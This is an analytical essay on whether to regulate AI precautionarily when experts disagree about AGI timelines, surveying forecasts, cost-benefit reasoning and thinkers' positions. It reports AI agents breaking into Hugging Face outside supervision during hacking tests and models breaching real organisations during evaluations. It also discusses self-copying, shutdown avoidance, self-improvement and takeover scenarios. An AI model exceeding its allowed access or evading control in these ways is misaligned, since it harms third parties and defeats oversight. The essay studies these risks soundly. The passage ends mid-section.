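# Precautionary regulation of AI when experts disagree about where its capabilities are heading

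## What do experts disagree about when they ask where AI is heading?

Governments adopt precautionary regulation to guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur, as they often do in environmental and medical law. The case for such rules faces an unusual difficulty in artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who know the technology best disagree about how fast its abilities will grow, whether they will level off, and where they will end. Some researchers expect machines within a few years that can do nearly all the cognitive work of skilled people. Others think such machines are decades away, or that today's methods cannot produce them at all.

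A legislator who faces this disagreement risks regulating too early, for systems that nobody ends up building, or too late, after companies and their customers have come to depend on the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, society can change a young technology cheaply but does not yet know what needs changing, and by the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. Legal scholars also point to the "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than legislatures, agencies and courts.

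The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was published in January 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that it needed updates in October and November of that year because AI capabilities were advancing too quickly for its annual cycle. The report is not legally binding, and a statute takes far longer to amend.

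### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Forecasters define the threshold differently, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. Under one of them, which scores systems on ten domains of human cognition, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* used a looser standard and argued that the best existing systems are already AGI.

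Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term describes AI's effects on society, so a system could count as AGI in a laboratory for years before any transformation followed. The current paradigm is the method developers use to build today's leading models. They train large neural networks on a great deal of data, and then train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

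Economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty since Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, a decision-maker can list the outcomes and defend a probability for each, as an insurer does with house fires. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. AI forecasters give many probabilities, but unlike the insurer, they have no record of past AGIs to check them against, and equally qualified people give answers decades apart.

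### Four disputes in one question

When people argue about where AI is heading, they conflate at least four disputes, and a person can hold almost any combination of positions on them.

Experts disagree, first, about whether scaling up the current paradigm will lead to AGI. Those who think it will rely on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error $E$ falls as a power of the computation $C$ used to train it: $E \propto C^{-a}$, where $a$ is a small positive number. Each doubling of $C$ cuts the error by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-a}$. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for it to stop. If human-written text runs short, they expect machine-generated data to fill the gap.

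Critics can accept all of this and still disagree, because the scaling law describes prediction error. More points on the same curve do not settle whether a low enough error amounts to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that models which generate text one fragment at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack sensory grounding, the capacity to plan and an internal model of how the world behaves. He proposes a different architecture that would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it.

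Whether language models will lead to AGI is a separate question from when AGI will arrive by any route. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of language models, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while noting that it could take much longer. Taken at face value, his forecast allows for the mid-2030s, which is earlier than many people who don't share his scepticism expect. His position also matters for drafting laws, since a rule that named large language models would miss the systems he expects to succeed them.

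AI might also automate AI research. If AI systems can do most of the work of AI researchers, each generation will speed up the development of the next, and decades of progress might take only years. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled this feedback loop in 2023 and found that even partial automation speeds up progress, so AI could go from slightly speeding up research to replacing researchers in a few years. His result depends heavily on how fast AI can take over research tasks and how many it can eventually take over, and nobody has measured either well. Sarma and colleagues note that no one has systematically replicated the model.

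Better measurement has not removed this disagreement. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies prediction. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) explains that people disagree about what even good measurements of AI's research ability imply. The two organisations therefore asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of accurate prediction) what would follow from several hypothetical results. FRI later devoted a round of a larger survey to the question, which it describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

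The last dispute is over how quickly AI's capabilities will affect society. Some experts expect a long delay, as with electric power, which American factories adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. They think AI will be held up by regulation, robotics, and the time organisations take to rearrange their work. Others answer that software needs no new factories, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the two best-known rival accounts of the coming decade, differ on the speed of these effects as much as on the technology itself.

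### The forecasts of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters when they expected AGI. Under the survey's unusually demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

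Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat them. The median member of each group puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Multiplying by that probability gives the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 as about 40%, and moves the year by which AGI becomes more likely than not to somewhere in the later 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, because medians of separate questions do not combine exactly. Panellists estimated whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, but a footnote describes the target differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

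The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is near the other end. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter. Much of its modelling centres on a milestone short of AGI, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, gives Ord's probability distribution for when AGI will arrive and reproduces that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

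Most of the remaining forecasts in the table come via a report by Sarma and colleagues, published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date of forecast | Central estimate | Spread and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | Models at Nobel laureate level across several fields | January 2026 | One to two years | None given |
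| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2026 | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many | Early 2026 | About 2033 | The same site's median stood near 2070 in 2020 |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2026 | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
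| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the panel's definition | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Assumes arrival before 2100 |
| AI researchers, in the survey series of the research group AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2023 | 2047 | Median stood at 2060 a year earlier |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the panel's definition | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065; assumes arrival before 2100 |
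| LeCun | Human-level AI | October 2024 | "Several years if not a decade" | Long tail; needs a new architecture |

The dates in these rows differ partly because of definitions. Metaculus has to write criteria that a judge can check, which narrows the target and probably makes its date earlier. Wording can affect forecasts as much as substance does. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 2047 for machines that do every task but 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

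Experts would still disagree if they shared a definition. In 2023, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each estimated the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their median estimates were far apart. Sarma and colleagues observe that even within a single organisation, people with similar training draw very different conclusions from the same data.

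Experts also change their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) charts the forecasts of a handful of named people. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did so. Lawmakers who tied a law to the prevailing date would have had to loosen it and then tighten it within about sixteen months.

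### The spread inside a single forecast

Comparing medians hides how uncertain each forecaster is, which matters more to a planner. Kokotajlo counts as a leading voice for short timelines, yet he gives only a 27% chance that his threshold is reached by 2028, the most likely year in his forecast. His distribution has a long tail of later dates. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later terms. On Kokotajlo's numbers, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one.

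Ord thinks much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. Those who worry about catastrophe stress that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative commentators reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true under his own distribution. He recommends that everyone adopt a broad distribution, since informed people disagree and nobody is well placed to dismiss the others' views. That advice assumes the experts are about equally reliable. Someone with good reasons to trust one camp over another could reasonably hold a narrower view, so the experts' track records matter, and those are mixed.

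The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 38 short-range questions they had answered in 2022. As of mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, which gives policymakers little reason to follow one and ignore the other.

Waiting for the forecasts to narrow does not look promising either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are close, when only blunt and hurried responses remain. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, applied to forecasting.

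### The same measurements, read two ways

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely discussed measure of AI progress. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, so it grew a little more than threefold each year. By December 2025 it was nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was above the trend.

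A second measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

People who expect AGI soon extrapolate these trends. If the seven-month doubling continues, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. If the recent acceleration persists, they could do so in late 2026 or early 2027. Much of AI research consists of projects of that length, so on this view the time horizon is also relevant to whether AI agents will automate AI research.

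Doubters raise several objections, and the measurements support some of them. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for work that matters. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart in May 2026, the model's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. METR also cautions that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Test questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to the tests that people watch. Both problems also affect laws that rely on such scores. Even if the scores were accurate, extrapolating from them could not predict a plateau.

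Yet AI progress has not slowed over the past eighteen months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, reviewed past forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best system had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as significant as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated it.

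Todd has a stake in the result, and he chose which forecasts to score. Still, the forecasters had committed to numbers in advance, and most of the misses were in the same direction. These misses are evidence about something narrower than AGI. Machines can check answers in mathematics and coding, which makes those fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and success there does little to answer LeCun's objection about planning and the physical world. Todd also reports that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, the large effects on output and employment have not appeared. Those who predict slow diffusion can therefore accept every benchmark result without changing their position.

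### An attempt to argue it out

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether sustained discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint inquiry by people who disagree, which focused more on the danger from AI than on the date of AGI. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were domain experts concerned about AI, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously.

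Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change each side's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Most of these questions were due to be resolved by 2030.

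The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

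Surprisingly, both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, whereas the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large animals once humans arrived.

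The study's twenty-two participants were picked because they disagreed, so they can't represent the whole field, and those concerned about risk were recruited through a funder with its own views. But the study is evidence against the hope that agreeing on a capability forecast would resolve the disagreement about risk.

Later surveys show experts and superforecasters much closer together, at least on timing, with their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI three years apart. Both groups have also raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These panellists are not the people who argued in 2023, so the figures cannot show that either side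 persuaded the other. Experts also still disagree widely among themselves about when AGI will arrive, with 25 years between the lower and upper quartiles of their forecasts.

Newer estimates of the danger from AI depend strongly on how its capabilities progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. Without assuming any particular rate of progress, experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 of a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%.

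Most of the questions from 2023 resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) leaves open how much either side's accuracy on them should raise trust in its forecasts for 2100. Governments may well have acted by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will have blocked or limited the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by then. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count the order because the models had already been released.

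## Does the case for regulation depend on current systems leading to general intelligence?

Legislators can want AI safety rules for at least four reasons, and only one of them assumes that today's systems lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yet opponents of such rules often argue that language models will never become generally intelligent, so there is nothing to regulate. Some supporters accept the same link and defend their proposals by stressing how near AGI is. Both arguments imply that a government must settle whether current systems lead to AGI before it can act.

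| Rationale | What has to be true about the future | Must the current paradigm lead to AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm: systems already in use injure people or damage property | People go on using them | No |
| Near-term harm: somewhat better systems will do more damage | Developers keep making modest improvements | No |
| AGI by any route: a generally intelligent system causes a catastrophe | Somebody builds AGI, by whatever method, soon enough for today's rules to matter | No |
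| Self-improvement: today's kind of system takes over AI research and soon outruns human control | The current paradigm reaches AGI, or at least expert skill in AI research | Yes |

People rarely say which rationale for regulation they mean. A sceptic who shows that language models cannot automate AI research has answered the self-improvement rationale but not the others in the table. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they cite a hacking incident to justify limits on how capable a model may become. The incident supports rules about hacking, but capability limits need a further argument.

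### Harm from systems that already exist

The case for regulating AI because of present harm became much easier to make in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents were operating outside human supervision, according to an AFP report in Gulf News. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

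The companies' own risk ratings also rose. In September OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on its scale and one it had given no earlier model. Anthropic wrote in June that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could substantially help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies graded their own products on scales they wrote themselves. Some sceptics also suspect that alarming statements help AI firms look powerful and attract investors.

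The independent evidence on biology is less alarming. In a randomised trial, novices who had mid-2025 AI models to help them in a biology laboratory did not do significantly better than novices without them. This does not contradict Anthropic's statement, which was about well-resourced attackers and a newer model. The trial could also have missed a small effect, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by early October. For now, the case for regulation based on present harm is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

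Bloomberg's editors think the incidents justify prudence more than panic. In The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a reprint of their 2026 editorial, they attribute the incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering rather than mysterious new abilities. They say standard methods of isolating systems during tests and continuously monitoring their behaviour would reduce such failures. Although they regard claims about extinction as far from an expert consensus, they want Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, clarify who is liable for harm to outsiders, and pay for government testing of high-risk models.

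Their diagnosis helps the case for rules of this kind, because the failures came from companies neglecting known precautions, and a legislator can require those precautions. It would be harder to know what to require if the failures had come from abilities that nobody understands.

However, the benefit of a law is only what it adds to what companies would do anyway, and they have taken some precautions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. In September the heads of leading firms agreed at the White House to internal controls, outside audits and more oversight by their boards. The agreement is voluntary, and competition makes such promises harder to keep. Earlier in the year Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that less careful rivals would come to dominate the industry.

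In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio compares AI risk to the damage done by fossil fuels and by drugs such as thalidomide, where companies profited while other people were harmed. The comparison doesn't depend on any view about AGI, but it does require evidence that firms underspend on safety. The July incidents provide that evidence for security during testing, but hardly any for other areas of safety.

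### Slightly better systems, and many more of them

The case for regulation based on near-term harm rests on only one more assumption than the case based on present harm, which is that models will keep getting somewhat better for a few more years. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies this. LeCun argues that language models will stop short of human-level intelligence, but a system can fall well short of that and still be better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra.

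Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent voice on AI safety, told AFP that existential fears are not about current systems. For the next year or two, he is more worried about people misusing AI, for example in a terrorist attack. He still wants governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine. In the same report, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage forecasts of doom "absolutely unscientific" but still urged governments to regulate AI in an agile way. They disagree about how seriously to take the risk of extinction, but both want regulation.

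Some researchers argue that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching general intelligence. Andrew Critch and David Krueger made this a central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), arguing that a variety of advanced capabilities could be enough, even in a system that doesn't meet the usual definitions of human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. They wrote more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so they can't have been extrapolating from its success.

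In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes one way this might happen. She contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative version, AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions and leaves critical systems vulnerable, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

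Accumulative risk grows with how widely people use AI and how closely the systems depend on one another, so it could keep growing for years after the models stopped improving. It is also much harder to establish than a break-in at Hugging Face. Kasirzadeh reasons about how complex systems fail and does not measure how far any society has weakened, so her work is better support for monitoring than for a costly restriction.

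### AGI by another route, or by this one

Bengio's 2024 essay clearly makes the case for regulation based on the prospect of AGI by any route. He accepts much of what the sceptics say about language models. He writes that closing the gaps between those models and human intelligence "may require new breakthroughs", and that the dialogue systems of the time did not reason or plan as well as people do.

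He still wants governments to start regulating, for two reasons. One is that nobody can be sure AGI won't come from adding "some trick on top of current methods". One possibility he suggests is combining the knowledge of a language model with the planning of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The other reason is that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to set up. If a treaty takes ten years and AGI is fifteen years off, diplomats have five years to start work on it.

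This second reason holds under almost any forecast in the debate. LeCun's forecast of "several years if not a decade" leaves less time than many treaties have needed. Bengio's point about timing best supports measures that need a long lead, such as training inspectors, creating an agency or negotiating with other countries. It gives no reason to impose restrictions early if a legislature could pass them in a month.

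The case for regulation based on self-improvement requires stronger assumptions and is used to support stronger measures. Bengio describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. An AI that matched the best human AI researchers could be dangerous even without other human skills. Its owners could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, around the clock, possibly inside a single company, and going from AGI to AI far beyond human ability might take months.

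On this account, governments would have almost no time to react, so its proponents tend to favour limits on development itself that take effect before the process begins. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

Even this rationale doesn't quite require current systems to lead to AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research but very bad at law or nursing. But if LeCun's criticisms are right, they also count against current systems leading to excellent AI researchers, because research takes planning. Someone persuaded by him can reasonably set aside the case from self-improving language models, and with it much of the argument for acting before anything has visibly gone wrong.

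### Where six well-known voices stand

Views about whether the current paradigm will lead to general intelligence do not settle views about regulation. The best-known participants in the debate do not divide into believers who favour rules and sceptics who oppose them.

| | Wants government safety measures for the most capable systems now | Opposes such measures, or puts others first |
|---|---|---|
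| **Expects the current paradigm to reach AGI** | Amodei | None of the six |
| **Doubts it, or thinks more is needed** | Bengio, Marcus | LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor |

Amodei's position is the clearest. He gives one of the shortest timelines in the field, and in July 2026 he joined more than 1,000 technology workers who asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. In the 2024 essay, Bengio thought progress might continue at the same rate or might stall for decades, and he recommended planning for both.

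Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in the title of a 2024 essay that scaling "will never get us to AGI", and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI. He is also one of the more insistent advocates of regulation. He told the US Senate in 2023 that AI products should pass a safety review before wide release, much as medicines do, and in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) he called for a dedicated agency.

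LeCun shares Marcus's view of the technology but disagrees with him about regulation. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he opposed a California safety bill for large models, arguing that governments should regulate the applications of AI and leave research and development alone.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to place in the table. In 2024 they saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce AGI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they warned against drastic measures such as restricting who may build powerful models, but they supported incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and work on society's ability to absorb harm. They would belong with Marcus if the left-hand column had a looser heading.

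None of the six is both confident in the current paradigm and opposed to regulation, but other people are. Bengio describes accelerationists who think any slowdown would sacrifice enormous medical and economic gains, and he notes that many of them stand to profit. President Trump has also argued that restrictions might leave America second to China. Both positions are coherent, since a person who expects AGI soon may also expect large losses from a delay.

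The table shows that people can agree about the technology and still disagree about regulating it. Marcus and LeCun hold nearly the same view of language models, but they differ over how much harm today's products do, how far to trust the companies, and what downsides regulation would have. Six famous people are not a representative sample, however, and the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional estimates showed that forecasts of capability do affect how worried experts are.

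### When does a rule pay for itself?

An invented example shows how these disagreements fit together. Suppose that a rule costs society $C$, counting compliance, enforcement and the benefits that people forgo. It prevents present harm worth $h$. Without the rule, a catastrophe that would do damage $L$ has probability $p$, and the rule cuts that probability by a fraction $r$. The rule's expected net benefit is

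$$h + rpL - C,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{C-h}{rL}.$$

The first example is a light rule, perhaps a duty to report serious incidents, that costs 1 and prevents present harm worth 2. The right-hand side is negative, so the rule is worth adopting even if $p$ is zero. A legislator who is certain that AGI will never exist should still vote for it, and the forecasts in the previous section are irrelevant to the decision.

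Suppose a strict rule, such as a limit on building more capable models, costs 50, prevents the same present harm worth 2, and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do damage of 1,000. Its expected benefits exceed its cost only if $p$, the chance of catastrophe without the rule, is above $48/500$, or 9.6%. Forecasts therefore matter a great deal to the decision. Someone who puts $p$ at 15% expects a net gain of 27, while someone who puts it at 5% expects a net loss of 23.

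Whether a strict rule passes the test also depends on which systems it covers. Suppose the total chance of catastrophe is 15%, but only 5 percentage points of it come from the current paradigm and the rest from methods that nobody has developed yet. A strict rule that covers only large language models can reduce only those 5 points, so it fails. The same rule passes if it covers any system with dangerous abilities. Under these assumptions, the rule has to cover 9.6 of the 15 points, or about 64% of the total risk, to pass.

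Someone who doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, but still takes the prospect of it seriously, has reason to want rules that also cover other kinds of AI and to oppose strict rules aimed only at language models. In practice, broader rules could still miss systems built with a new method, because regulators often identify powerful systems by the computation used to train them, and a new method might need far less.

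Expecting AGI isn't enough to justify the strict rule either. The $p$ in the formula is the chance of catastrophe, which is smaller than the chance of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in the relevant period, and that catastrophe has a 10% chance if it does, has a $p$ of 4%. On the invented numbers, that person should accept the light rule but reject the strict one.

A legislator who can pass the light rule should also judge the strict one by what it adds. Any cheaper measure that works therefore raises the value of $p$ needed to justify a more expensive one. If the light rule already cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the strict rule costs an extra 49, prevents no further present harm and adds only 0.4 to $r$, so it is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds 12.25%.

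The example assumes that all the quantities are known and that a small chance of a huge loss is as bad as a certain loss equal to its expected value. People who reject those assumptions may judge the strict rule differently, but they have little reason to change their minds about the light one, because its benefits don't depend on $p$.

### Is a 1% chance enough?

Some philosophers think that even a very small $p$ is enough to justify regulation. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) gives an argument he calls "ultra-minimal". He claims that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is only a matter of time, since nothing rules it out in principle and nobody should assume that politics will prevent it. He concludes that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.

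He adds that no one can be confident that humanity would long survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Even if progress is gradual, people might slowly lose control of their own affairs. He argues that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and that a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade counts as credible. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

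Chappell's argument for regulation is based on the possibility of AGI by any route. It uses as few premises as possible, none of which mentions language models, and Chappell invites critics to name the premise they reject.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who uses the name fergusq rejected the 1% figure, arguing that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade is well below 1% unless evidence raises it. Fergusq doesn't count current progress as such evidence, because language models can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack. Fergusq added that neural networks and their training methods are old, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Fergusq also recalled that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned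 computer could do in 1843, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a period of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it may be close, than in a decade picked at random. Lovelace's contemporaries could have allowed for rapid progress while thinking it 99% likely that they would soon hit an obstacle. Another commenter, David Mathers, started from a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, and even dividing the next decade's chance by five leaves 0.5%.

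Chappell has the stronger argument. To put the probability far below 1%, a critic must be nearly certain both that current methods are irrelevant and that nobody will find the missing piece soon. LeCun is as firm as anyone about the first point, but his own forecast contradicts the second. The 1% figure is still a judgement that no experiment can confirm, which raises the separate question of whether such numbers should guide policy at all.

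It is less clear how strict a rule a 1% chance would justify. In the invented example, suppose that superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and would certainly cause the catastrophe. The strict rule would lose money unless $L$ were at least 9,600, nearly ten times the figure assumed. If superintelligence had only a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, $L$ would have to be at least 19,200. People who count the loss of all future generations will put $L$ far higher, and for them a 1% chance can justify almost any cost. Others will take that conclusion as a sign that the method is flawed.

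Chappell's own claim is more limited. In a footnote he leaves open what form the response should take and says he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. Read that way, his argument supports research and cheap precautions but doesn't cover strict rules.

Fergusq's second argument doesn't depend on the probability. Even at 1%, Fergusq argued, AI safety would be a poor cause to support, because companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on it and because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. The first reason matters to a donor deciding where the next pound does most good, but a legislator can pass a worthwhile law on a subject that is already well funded. The second reason is more serious for both. It amounts to saying that $r$ is zero in the formula, and if a rule doesn't reduce the risk, a larger $L$ doesn't make it more worthwhile.

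Other critics develop this into the objection that precaution cannot cover every conceivable path to AGI. Scientists hold several incompatible theories of how intelligence works, and there may be far more that nobody has thought of yet. A safety technique designed for one kind of mind might be useless for another, or make it more dangerous. A government that spends a billion preparing for AGI must therefore either bet on one theory or fund basic science, which it would do anyway. Waiting might even save money, because once researchers understand how AGI will work, they could learn more from a modest grant than from a fortune spent today.

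The objection is persuasive against research or rules tied to one design. But it goes too far when it treats all the paths alike, because their number matters less than how likely each one is. Several of the world's richest companies are spending most of their money on a single path, and a government can reasonably give that path more weight than a theory no laboratory is pursuing. Precaution against it could be worthwhile even if many other paths remain open.

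Some rules also work without any theory of intelligence. If the law requires developers to report that a system can break into hospital networks, the duty applies regardless of how the system works. The same is true of rules on security against theft, protection for employees who raise concerns, and liability for damage. Bloomberg's editors want similar measures for reasons unrelated to AGI. A small laboratory with a cheap new method might escape a regulator's notice, but incomplete rules can still be worthwhile.

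The risk of waiting to regulate depends on how much time will pass between scientists understanding AGI and somebody building it. The critics assume there will be ample time. On Bengio's account of self-improvement, there may be hardly any, and a legislature that needs years to act would be too late. The objection therefore defeats the idea that a 1% chance justifies every precaution, but not the case for a smaller set of measures that impose little burden and apply regardless of how AI systems are designed.

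### What a technical plateau would buy

Many people who doubt the current paradigm take comfort in the thought that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), examines how much comfort this thought offers. The paper begins with a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. It then sorts the ways humanity might survive into four "survival stories".

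In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, while in a cultural plateau humanity prevents this by banning the necessary research. In the other two stories, extremely powerful systems do arrive. Under alignment, their goals keep them from destroying humanity, and under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to do so.

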